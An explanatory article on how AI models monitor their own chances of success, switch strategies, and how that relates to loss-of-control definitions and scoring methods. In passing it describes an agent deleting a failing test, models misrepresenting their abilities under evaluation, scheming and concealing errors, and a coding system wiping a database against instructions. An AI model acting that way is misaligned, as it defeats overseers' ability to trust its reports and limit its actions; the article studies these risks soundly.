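# Strategy selection and self-monitoring in AI models, and whether they bear on loss of control

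## What self-monitoring, strategy selection and loss of control mean

An AI model is self-monitoring when it tracks how well its work is going, including its chance of success. Strategy selection means choosing a method for a task and switching to another when the first does badly. Psychologists have studied these abilities in people since the 1970s, mostly under the name metacognition, and computer scientists have more recently looked for them in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The abilities matter more as models work for longer without a person there to notice bad work and object. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer constrain, correct or stop an AI system. Whether self-monitoring and strategy selection make it more or less likely is a separate and much less settled question.

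Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes an online shop charge some customers twice. The agent edits the payment function and runs the project's tests, and one test fails. It edits the function twice more, and the same test fails each time. The agent can now repeat its approach by making another edit of the same kind in the same place. It can switch, perhaps by dropping the idea that the payment function is at fault and reading the code that calls it. It can ask the programmer. Or it can stop, restore the original code and report that it found no fix.

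Any of these choices can be right. A fourth edit makes sense if the error message has been changing in a way that suggests progress, but is probably a waste if the message has stayed the same. Asking makes sense when someone is available to answer. To choose well, an agent has to estimate how well its current method is working and use that estimate to decide what to do next. It can fail at either step. It may treat the third failure as bad luck, or it may write in its notes that the approach is not working and then make the same edit again.

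### Watching and directing

The psychologist John Flavell introduced the word "metamemory" in 1971 for people's monitoring and control of their own learning and remembering. Metacognition is the wider term for what people know about their own thinking and how they use that knowledge. Most later researchers have used the framework in Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), which splits thinking into two levels. The object level carries out tasks such as memorising a word or searching for a name, and the meta level holds a running model of how those tasks are going.

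Information flows between the levels in two directions. In monitoring, it travels up and changes the meta level's picture of the work. Control sends information down to change the work itself by starting, continuing or ending an action. Nelson and Narens compare the two flows to listening and speaking through a telephone handset. In AI safety, "control" usually means people's control over machines, so "regulation" is a less ambiguous word for the downward flow.

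Their running example is a student preparing for an exam. The student sets a standard of mastery for each item, studies it, judges how well they have learned it, and compares that judgement with the standard. If the item falls short, the student gives it more time, picks a strategy from a mental library that records roughly how fast each strategy works on each kind of item, and repeats the process. The coding agent fits this loop fairly well. Its standard is that the tests pass, it judges its work from the test run, and it regulates its work by choosing what to do next. To change strategy, it also needs a library with more than one way to fix a bug, however well it monitors its work.

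Nelson and Narens treat monitoring as logically independent of control because sending instructions down brings no information back up. A system with only the downward flow gives instructions without getting feedback, while one with only the upward flow has information but no power to act on it, which they illustrate with a time traveller who may not alter history. The agent that records its own failure and then repeats the edit resembles the second case. It shows a monitoring-action gap, in which a model has a usable signal that it will fail but does not act on it.

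People are not very good at any of this either. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would get it completely right in a later test, and they then recalled 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens also report that people's judgements of how hard an item will be to learn, how well they have learned it, and whether they know an answer they can't recall do not correlate highly with one another. They suspected that several different things underlie these judgements. The same may well be true of models, in which case a good result on one test of self-monitoring would be little evidence of how a model will do on another.

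Their approach to self-reports also applies to AI models. They regard a person as an imperfect measuring device for that person's own mental processes, so they treat a report of confidence as something to explain, not as a direct reading of those processes. A model's statement that it is 90% sure should be treated the same way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry gives one reason why such reports go wrong in people. Information that is easy to process is often correct, but in hurried reasoning the fluency of our own response can make a wrong answer seem right. AI models write fluently whether or not they are right, so they probably have a similar problem.

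### A loose word

The term "metacognition" became more common in research on language models from about 2023, and it is now used for many different things. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found no agreed definition. Many papers use the term when a model reviews and revises its answer, which matches the psychologists' idea only loosely. Others apply it to a model's ability to judge its own competence from its internal representations, or to its belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. One definition in the survey, Fleig-Goldstein's "meta-reflection", comes close to strategy selection. It requires a model to maintain its performance by changing strategy when the constraints of the task change, in cases where the old strategy would have done worse. It also requires visible evidence that the strategy changed.

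That last definition is demanding, and looser ones admit much weaker evidence. A confidence score is evidence about monitoring but not regulation. Even as a measure of monitoring, it can have good calibration and poor discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual success rates, and discrimination is how well they separate the tasks a model solves from those it fails. A model that gives every task a 70% chance of success, and solves 70% of them, has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its scores don't help in deciding which task to abandon. A revised answer shows that behaviour changed, but not that monitoring caused the change, because a model prompted to check its work can revise its first answer without any idea whether it was wrong.

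Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, make this harder to sort out. Their text often contains what looks like self-checking, but writing "let me check" does not itself amount to checking, in any model. Liu and colleagues describe research in which such reflection often had minimal effect on the model's confidence, and other research in which DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, failed at the simple monitoring task of detecting the length of its own reasoning. Their survey covers models up to about GPT-5.2, so it does not show how the models of late 2026 do on the same tests.

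### Models, scaffolds and tests

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that performs actions, observes their effects and uses the feedback to adapt what it does. In practice, such an agent is a language model plus ordinary software, which the paper calls a harness and which is also commonly called a scaffold. The harness builds the prompts, calls the tools, tracks the state of the work, and runs the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is done.

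This makes it harder to tell whether the model or the scaffold detected the failure. Suppose the scaffold contains a rule that hands the task back to the programmer after three failed test runs. The coding agent will then ask for help at a sensible moment even if the model inside it would have kept editing. The difference hardly matters to a customer, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know what the model will do in a scaffold without that rule.

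Test results also depend on whether the test measures capability or propensity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define a system's capabilities as the behaviours it can perform under ideal conditions, with enough resources and the best possible elicitation (testers' efforts to bring out its full ability). Its propensities are the behaviours it tends to display in real deployment, with ordinary prompts and the usual safety mechanisms. If a tester tells the coding agent to estimate its chance of success before every edit, it might switch methods after the second failure, which shows a capability. In everyday use, its propensity might be to make ten edits in a row.

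Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do things that could enable severe harm. They mostly measure what a model can do when it tries. Companies tie thresholds in their safety policies to the results of these evaluations. In 2025, for example, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Strategy selection can affect those results even when a test isn't designed to measure it. A model that keeps repeating a failing method may score badly on a task it could have done another way, and testers may then underestimate its abilities.

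### Two definitions of loss of control

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define loss of control as a state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operator cannot prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. They call this state hypothetical and write that there is not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for it, although they collect many behaviours that they regard as warning signs.

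Stix and colleagues classify loss of control by how much damage it causes and whether people can contain it. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control, but judged only 12 concrete enough to put a price on. From these they drew up a scale with three levels. "Deviation" is limited harm that people can easily contain, "Bounded" loss of control is great harm that people can contain, perhaps at great cost, and "Strict" loss of control is maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict. Stix and colleagues think Deviation should not count as loss of control, and they set its upper limit at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events.

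The scale is useful, but I would not lean on the number, if a report could lean.

*(Correction: delete the one-sentence paragraph above, which breaks the third-person rule. The text continues from here.)*

The scale is useful, but its dollar threshold is less well supported than it looks. People who write disaster scenarios tend to write about large disasters, so the absence of small ones in the literature is little evidence of where loss of control begins. Stix and colleagues also used the same economic estimate for how severe a scenario is and how hard it is to interrupt, so both axes of their graph plot the same number.

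The two reports' definitions can classify the same event differently. Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. They class this as Deviation because the damage was small and regaining control was simple. Under the Institute's wording, the classification would depend only on whether the operator could reverse the outcome. The reports also differ on slow change. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, while Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain.

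An agent that repeats a hopeless edit all night wastes money, but this isn't loss of control by either definition. Poor self-monitoring is not among the Institute's seven indicators, which include scheming, deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. The nearest indicator is self-preserving behaviour, which includes concealing errors, and an agent has to detect an error before it can conceal it. Stix and colleagues note that both the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the International AI Safety Report list situational awareness, which covers a system's understanding of its own limitations. A connection between self-monitoring and loss of control is therefore plausible but indirect.

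### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who thinks self-monitoring matters for loss of control needs three things to be true:

- Models have the ability: they can tell that an approach is failing, and change it.
- The ability is distinct from general capability, so that two models with equal scores on ordinary tasks can differ in it.
- It predicts autonomous risk, meaning that a measure of it improves forecasts of the harm a model might do when acting on its own.

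Models could have the ability without it being distinct from general skill. A model that understands the payment code better will probably also read the failing test better and think of more alternatives. If these skills all improve together, a test of strategy selection is just a more laborious way to measure coding skill. Liu and colleagues report a fairly consistent link between model size and metacognitive ability, which is some evidence for this, though the data are few and come from either very small models or large commercial ones of undisclosed size. They also cite contrary evidence from Cacioli, who found that models with similar task performance differed substantially in how informative their confidence was. Cacioli also found that a model's results varied by subject, which makes it harder to treat metacognition as one ability.

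Showing that self-monitoring is a distinct ability would not show that it predicts danger. Handwriting, for example, is distinct from intelligence but does not predict who will commit fraud. Self-monitoring could have large effects and still predict little if some of them reduce danger and others increase it. Liu and colleagues note that a model that recognises a flawed path can leave it before doing damage, but that a dishonest model can use what it knows about its own abilities to misrepresent them in a test. The coding agent that realises its edits will not work may ask the programmer for help, or it may delete the failing test. Which it does depends on its propensities, and we cannot infer those from a measure of self-monitoring alone.

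The prediction could also come true because strategy selection is just general capability. It would then track risk about as well as general capability does, and measuring it would add nothing. Measuring strategy selection is useful for safety only if it improves a forecast that already accounts for the model's general capability scores.

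## Estimating the chance of success on a task

Before the coding agent in the payment example edits any code, it could estimate how likely it is to fix the bug. A good estimate would let it turn the job down, or at least warn the programmer not to count on a fix by the evening. To get such estimates, researchers usually show a model a task, tell it not to attempt the task yet, and ask for its percentage chance of success. They then have the model attempt the same task in a separate conversation and compare the estimate with the result.

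A single forecast shows almost nothing about how well a model forecasts, because a task with a 70% chance of success still fails three times in ten. Judging a model's forecasts requires many of them and a way to score them. Several scoring methods are in common use, and they can rank the same two models differently.

### Scoring forecasts

Suppose Model A and Model B each attempt ten coding tasks and each solve five. Model A gave each task a 50% chance of success. Model B gave 95% to each of the five tasks it went on to solve and 75% to each of the five it failed.

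Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the success rate. Models A and B both succeed on 50% of tasks. Model A's average stated probability is also 50%, so its overconfidence is zero. Model B's average is 85%, so it is overconfident by 35 points. This measure misses errors that cancel out. A model that solved half the tasks would also have an overconfidence of zero if it gave 0% to every task it solved and 100% to every task it failed, even though every forecast would be as wrong as possible.

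Expected calibration error detects that case. It groups similar forecasts into bins, finds the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin, and averages the absolute gaps, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin. Model B's forecasts of 95% are 5 points too low and its forecasts of 75% are 75 points too high, so its expected calibration error is 40 points. The result depends on how the bins are chosen. If one bin held every forecast above 50%, Model B's error would be 35 points. The measure also ignores discrimination, so Model A gets a perfect score for ten identical forecasts.

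The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. Model A scores 0.25 and Model B scores about 0.28. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a bad score doesn't show which of them is poor.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed task, with a tie counting as half. The ten tasks make 25 pairs of one solved and one failed task. Model B orders all 25 correctly, and Model A ties on all of them.

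| Measure | Perfect score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0 | 35 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 40 points |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A does better on three of the four measures, but Model B's forecasts are much more useful. A programmer who knew Model B's record could subtract 35 points from each forecast, which would leave 60% for the solved tasks and 40% for the failed ones and improve the Brier score to 0.16. Better still, the programmer could predict failure whenever the forecast is below 85% and success otherwise, and would then be right about all ten tasks. No rule of this kind can help Model A, because its forecasts are the same for all ten tasks and so contain no information about which ones it would solve.

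The correction works only if Model B's bias stays the same on new tasks and someone applies it. If Model B acts on its uncorrected estimate of 75%, it will still take on the five tasks it is going to fail.

AUROC also has limitations. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model that gave a 3% chance of success to every task it solved and 2% to every task it failed would score a perfect 1. The score also depends on the choice of tasks. If half are trivial and half are nearly impossible, a model can get a high AUROC by noticing which tasks look hard, something any competent outsider could do.

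Skill at a task also affects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so psychologists often correct for it with a ratio, meta-d′/d′. The denominator, d′, measures how well a person tells two kinds of item apart, such as true and false statements, in units of the noise in their judgement. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce confidence ratings as informative as that person's. Someone with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1 has a ratio of 0.5, meaning that their confidence reflects only part of the information behind their answers. The ratio doesn't measure calibration, and it becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero. It also requires a task that involves telling two kinds of item apart, which fixing a bug does not, so it can't be calculated for Models A and B.

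A simpler, related measure works for any question with a right answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether they knew the answers. The hit rate is the share of yes answers among the questions a model got right, and the false alarm rate is the share among those it got wrong. Their measure, type-2 d′, converts both rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracts the false alarm position from the hit position. Zero means that a yes carries no information, and Park and colleagues treat about 1 as moderate.

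Their results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash show why a measure like this is necessary. The model answered 93% of the questions correctly, and its yes or no matched the result 91% of the time, the highest rate among the three commercial models they tested. But a model with the same accuracy that always said yes would have matched 93% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash said yes to about 97% of the questions it got right and about 88% of those it got wrong, which gives a type-2 d′ of 0.68. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had higher d′ scores, 0.94 and 0.95, although their answers matched the result less often. As models get better at a task, always saying yes would match the result more often, so the match rate becomes less informative about self-monitoring.

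### Forecasts for coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran the most direct version of the experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They tested models from three families, Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, on 1,140 single-step Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The newest models were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the prompt, they asked each model how likely it was to solve the task in a single attempt and told it to reply with only a percentage. They also warned it that predicting success and then failing would be a very costly mistake.

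Every model was overconfident anyway. Most discriminated better than chance, so their forecasts contained some information about which tasks they would solve. In terms of the ten-task example, they had a milder form of Model B's fault and some of Model A's. Correcting their average forecast would help, but they would still give many of the tasks they failed higher forecasts than tasks they solved.

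Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks and found that forecasts improved with capability only among the Claude models. Claude's overconfidence fell with each step up in capability, and its AUROC tended to rise. Llama and GPT models showed no trend on either measure. However, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

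The fall in Claude's overconfidence is weaker evidence of better self-monitoring than the rise in AUROC. If a model solves more tasks but keeps giving the same percentages, the gap between forecast and result shrinks without any improvement in self-monitoring. This explanation is more likely because BigCodeBench was one of the four benchmarks in the capability score. AUROC rises only if the forecasts separate successes from failures better, or at least if the remaining failures are easier to spot.

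Barkan and colleagues switched off reasoning in the models that had it, because a reasoning model could have solved the whole task in its hidden working before giving its forecast. But people now mostly use such models with reasoning on, and an agent that can spend a minute reading the code first may forecast more accurately than one that has to answer at once. When the same researchers moved to longer tasks and allowed reasoning, however, it did not clearly improve the forecasts.

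The coding study had no human programmers to compare with. It cites, as a rough comparison, research by Cash and colleagues on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures, in which language models separated their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better. The AUROC scores in that research were similar to those for the coding tasks, so many people may also be overconfident and only moderately good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

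### Tests that avoid self-reports

A model's stated chance of success, like a person's, is not a direct reading of its internal state. Models learn from a lot of human writing about confidence and doubt, and can produce a plausible number from that alone. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided this problem by adapting methods from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a trial when unsure.

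In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's total score on a series of hard questions, either answering each one or passing it to a teammate. The prompt shows how the teammate did on earlier questions, so the model can judge how good the teammate is. Ackerman had already tested each model alone on the same questions. If a model has some signal of its own confidence and uses it, it should answer the questions it got right in that test and pass the ones it got wrong to the teammate.

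A model could also pass on any question that looks difficult. Ackerman therefore controlled for features that an outsider could see, such as the topic, the length of the question and, for one set of questions, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many models still showed a link between their earlier results and their choices, but the link was weak. The highest correlation for any model on any set of questions was 0.3, where 1 is a perfect relationship. It rose to nearly 0.5 when Ackerman replaced right and wrong answers with a finer measure, how widely the model had spread its probability over the possible answers in the first test. The second figure is higher partly because it measures how far the model used whatever signal it had, even if that signal was a poor guide to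 whether its answer was right.

Newer models generally did better, although two of the newest, GPT-5 without reasoning and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, were unimpressive. GPT-5 may have done worse because it tended not to delegate. OpenAI's models nearly always answered more questions themselves than they should have, and some models rarely deferred even to a teammate with a perfect record. A model that rarely defers may have a usable signal of its chance of success that barely shows in its choices, so the game can understate its ability.

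Models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more of the questions that called for a number to their teammate, even though they were better than average at those. Nearly 30% of the question features that predicted delegation were misleading in this way. As a result, models rarely played the game well. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5, from October 2024, raised its team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on a set of science questions and 8.6 on a set of factual ones.

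Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict which answer it would give. The model sees a question from the first test and is told that its earlier answer, which the prompt does not show, was wrong. To avoid repeating that answer, it has to work out what it would have said. Because models sometimes change their answers for no reason, Ackerman compared this with a version in which the earlier answer had been lost in transmission rather than wrong. The best models changed their answers about half as much as they should have. Ackerman could rule out other explanations, such as picking at random, on both question sets only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. Some models that did well at one game did badly at the other, so knowing that one has an answer and knowing which answer it is seem to be partly separate skills.

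Researchers still dispute whether any of this is true introspection, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the current evidence is insufficient. An accurate forecast based on a careful reading of the task would be just as useful to a programmer deciding whether to trust the coding agent with a bug.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Models that forecast badly can be trained on their own results, an idea that goes back at least to 2022. That year, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, reported that a small extra component trained to read a model's internal activity predicted the model's accuracy better than the forecasts the model was trained to write out. Researchers still use the method, though the models tested then are outdated.

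In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained each of ten small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to predict, before answering a question, how much probability it would put on the correct option. The models included versions of Llama, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen. The multiple-choice questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models had to answer without reasoning. The researchers kept some topics out of the training to see whether the skill carried over to them.

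At first sight it did. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no relationship with their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training the correlation was 0.73, on topics absent from the training questions. (Some of the gain may come from the change of method, since the first figure uses percentages that the models wrote and the second uses the trained component.)

Yax and colleagues then asked whether the models had learned to predict accuracy or consistency. Consistency is how strongly a model favours one option, whether or not that option is correct. They defined it as 1 − H/log M, where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a standard measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts it all on one option.

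Consistency and accuracy usually go together, because a competent model mostly favours the right answer. But a model that strongly favours a wrong answer has high consistency and low accuracy. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is about 0.88 whichever option it favours. Its accuracy is 97% if that option is correct and 1% if it isn't.

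The forecasts followed consistency more closely than accuracy on questions unlike those in training. When Yax and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions and tested it on other medical topics, its forecasts correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model often predicted a high chance of success on questions where it reliably chose a wrong answer. It never predicted less than 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, though its accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

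Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The held-out arithmetic questions closely resembled the training questions, and the same model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The forecasts of models trained on arithmetic followed consistency instead when Yax and colleagues asked about science or medicine. Across all the test questions, forecasts followed consistency more closely the further a question was from its nearest neighbours in the training set.

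Yax and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of self-knowledge. Consistency is a property of the model's own state, so a model can use it for any question, and the models learned to do so early in training. Accuracy depends on facts outside the model. To predict it, the model needs something like a record of its results on similar questions, as an outside observer would. That record doesn't help on unfamiliar subjects. People may have the same limitation, since Yax and colleagues cite an experiment in which human confidence about visual judgements also followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

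Training may still have taught the models something general. A correlation of 0.81 with accuracy is useful, and most wrong answers are probably not ones a model would give every time. But those consistent errors are the ones a person would most want a warning about. A coding agent that would blame the payment function on every attempt may forecast success with great confidence and be wrong. Yax and colleagues tested small models recalling facts without reasoning, so this example extends their result to a very different case, a modern agent that can run the code and check.

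Park and colleagues found more encouraging evidence on whether such training generalises. They made many slightly altered copies of a small model, scored each copy on its answers to trivia questions and its yes-or-no claims to know them, and moved the model towards the copies that scored best. A correct answer with a yes earned 2 points, a wrong answer with a yes earned nothing, and any answer with a no earned 1. If the researchers had rewarded only agreement between claim and result, a model could have got full marks by deliberately answering every question wrongly and saying that it didn't know, so they gave the most points for correct answers with a yes.

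Type-2 d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02 for a version of Qwen with 3 billion parameters, slightly above the scores of the commercial models. The gains carried over to other sets of questions and to languages other than English. Park and colleagues also taught an even smaller model facts about invented events, which it could not have seen in earlier training. They then trained it to judge what it knew, using only ordinary trivia, and its type-2 d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

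The two papers probably don't conflict. Park and colleagues measured whether a model's "yes" separates right answers from wrong ones, but did not check how the model does it. A model that had learned to judge how consistent its own answers are would do better on their measure, and the improvement would carry over to new subjects, as Yax and colleagues would expect. It would still miss the wrong answers it gives consistently. Park and colleagues' trained Qwen models reached an AUROC of about 0.75, which is low enough to allow for many such errors.

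### Models that underestimate themselves

Some models understate how much they can answer correctly. In Park and colleagues' trivia test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 claimed to know 82% of the answers and got 93% right, while GPT 5.2 claimed to know 93% and got 85% right. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) found a larger gap using facts about the US economy tied to specific dates, such as month-end share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. GPT-5 answered 76% of the facts correctly but claimed to know only 38%, and most of the other leading models also understated their knowledge.

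GPT-5 was right about 61% of the facts it said it did not know, in a test where chance accuracy was about 27%. If all these percentages refer to the same facts, it must have been right about nearly all the facts it claimed to know, so only its claims of knowledge were reliable. Its threshold for claiming knowledge was probably far too high, at least for facts like these. A careful person would also hesitate to say "I know" about a share's exact price in some month years ago.

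The newest evidence is *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026), a quick experiment from December in which recent models estimated their own scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gave themselves similar scores.

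This does not overturn the results on overconfidence, because estimating an index score is different from estimating the chance of success on a task. A model can underestimate its score on a general scale and still give itself a 90% chance of fixing a bug that it will fail to fix. Estimating an index score also requires information about how the scale works and how other models have scored, and a model's training data may be out of date on both. But the models that Barkan and colleagues tested are at least about a year old, so Fable 5.2 may not show the same overconfidence on the same tasks, and might even be underconfident.

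Variengien also let the models use the web and write code to test their own abilities. The models barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from working out when their training data ended and inferring that they were a later model than they had assumed. Variengien suspects that models' beliefs about themselves come mainly from text about older models in their training data, and hardly at all from the millions of hard tasks they attempt in training. If that is right, the coding agent will have little idea how often it has fixed this kind of bug before unless someone gives it the record.

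## Noticing failure while the work is under way

Once the coding agent starts on the payment bug, it can see how the work is going and no longer has to rely on a forecast. Some of the evidence comes from outside, such as a failed test, an error message, or a report from the programmer that the shop has just charged another customer twice. The agent can also reread its change and consider whether it would stop the double charge.

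Outside feedback is usually better evidence, because a test result doesn't depend on what the agent believes. But a passing test shows only that the code does what that test checks. If nobody wrote a test for double charges, every test can pass with the bug still there.

Review has a different weakness, because the model is checking its own work. Suppose the agent chose the wrong fix because it believed that the shop sends each payment request once, when in fact the shop resends any request that times out. The same belief will probably lead the agent to approve the fix. Rereading can catch a misspelled variable, because the agent knows the right spelling, but it is much less likely to catch an error that follows from a false belief. The agent's own tests have the same problem, since it won't think to test a resent request.

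### Correcting errors without outside feedback

The best-known pessimistic result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and often did worse after trying, according to the summary in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Revision helps only if the model has some idea which answers are wrong. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and then changes ten answers at random, it will spoil about eight right answers and repair at most about two wrong ones.

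A model may leave an error uncorrected because it doesn't know better, or because it knows better but doesn't check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by inserting the same error into either the user's message or the model's own answer, which the model then continues. One of the simplest errors is the claim that 1 + 1 = 3. A model that corrects this claim in the user's message but not in its own answer has the knowledge to correct it.

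Tsui compares how often a model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own answer with how often it does so when the error is the user's. The "blind spot" is one minus the ratio of the first rate to the second, so a model with rates of 20% and 80% has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning, on tasks from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

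These figures probably overstate the problem. A model is prompted to respond to an error in a user's message, but it would often stop writing anyway at the point where the error appears in its own answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate who made the error from where it sits in the conversation. The models also had not made these errors themselves. When Tsui presented models' real errors as coming from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors that models could have caught in their own work. The low rate also suggests that models could not recognise many of their real mistakes wherever they appeared, as one would expect if reviewer and author share the same false beliefs.

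Training seems to cause the part of the blind spot that comes from not checking. Tsui found that several datasets commonly used to fine-tune models without reasoning contain almost no examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake, while text generated by reasoning models contains a great many. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without it. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 12% of the time with reasoning off, 84% with reasoning on, and 87% with reasoning off and "Wait" added.

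The 2023 result is out of date in one respect, because reasoning models often stop and correct themselves without a prompt. However, self-correction helps only with errors the model can recognise. Liu and colleagues cite research by Lu and colleagues in which reasoning models reinforced their own errors through flawed reflection.

A model with tools can also skip the review and discover an error from the result of its action. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a test in which a user quotes a slightly wrong command for an unfamiliar program. Claude Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first. Mythos 5 was more likely to run the command and correct it after it failed. Running the command first is efficient when a mistake only produces an error message, but not when it deletes something.

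### Confidence during long coding tasks

A coding agent gets outside feedback at almost every step, and Barkan and colleagues expected its predictions of its own success to improve as it works. They tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems, of which they could run 499. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls on each task, such as opening a file or running a command. After every call, the researchers asked it how likely it was to complete the task successfully. They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models, counting GPT 5.1 with and without reasoning as two. The newest were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

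The results went against the hypothesis for most of the models. Every Claude Sonnet model grew more overconfident, on average, as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues also asked each agent for an estimate after it submitted its work. For four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT 5.1 without reasoning), this last estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the estimate after the first call.

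The Sonnet models' discrimination improved early in the tasks and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved discrimination at first. But it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, which made the two groups harder to tell apart. An agent that is stuck after fifty calls has still read more files and made more edits than it had after five, and it may be treating that activity as progress. Several Sonnet models discriminated much better when Barkan and colleagues asked them to reflect on an answer they had submitted. Those models apparently had useful information about their chances that they hadn't used in their estimates during the task.

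Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend in slightly newer models. They tested GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, which often requires changes to several files. A separate agent built on the same model read the coding agent's work a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and estimated its chance of success. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, while its actual success rate was 27%. GPT's fell from 67% to 47% over the same period, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%.

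Confidence fell by similar amounts whether the work ended in success or failure, so the drop is weak evidence that an agent had noticed it was in trouble. Claude's estimates fell by 46 points on the tasks it solved and by 38 on those it failed. A scaffold that stopped the work whenever Claude's estimate dropped below some threshold would have been about as likely to stop a run that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail. Gemini was a partial exception. Its AUROC, which measures how well its estimates separated successes from failures, rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though that figure is imprecise because there were only 22 successes.

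The two experiments' results may differ in direction because the researchers questioned different agents. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned an onlooker and told it to consider signs of confusion. A rise or fall in confidence alone did not reliably predict how the task would end in either experiment.

### Reviewing a finished patch

Kaddour and colleagues also had a reviewer, again built on the same model, judge the finished patch (the set of code changes an agent proposes). The reviewer could read the code but not run it, so it got no new outside feedback. Gemini's reviewers gave the patches an average 77% chance of being correct, but 22% of them were correct. Claude's reviewers gave 61%, and 27% were correct.

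Seeing the patch may even have made the predictions worse. For all three models, a reviewer that saw only the task and the original code was slightly better at telling successes from failures than one that also saw the patch, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. A reviewer that had not seen a patch gave a 45% chance of success, because the agent might not know the exact name of a required setting in Chromium, the software the browser is built on. A reviewer that saw the patch gave 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

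The researchers then told the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a patch was correct. In a task about search results on a library website, the patch again failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would leave out the new field, and gave it 25%.

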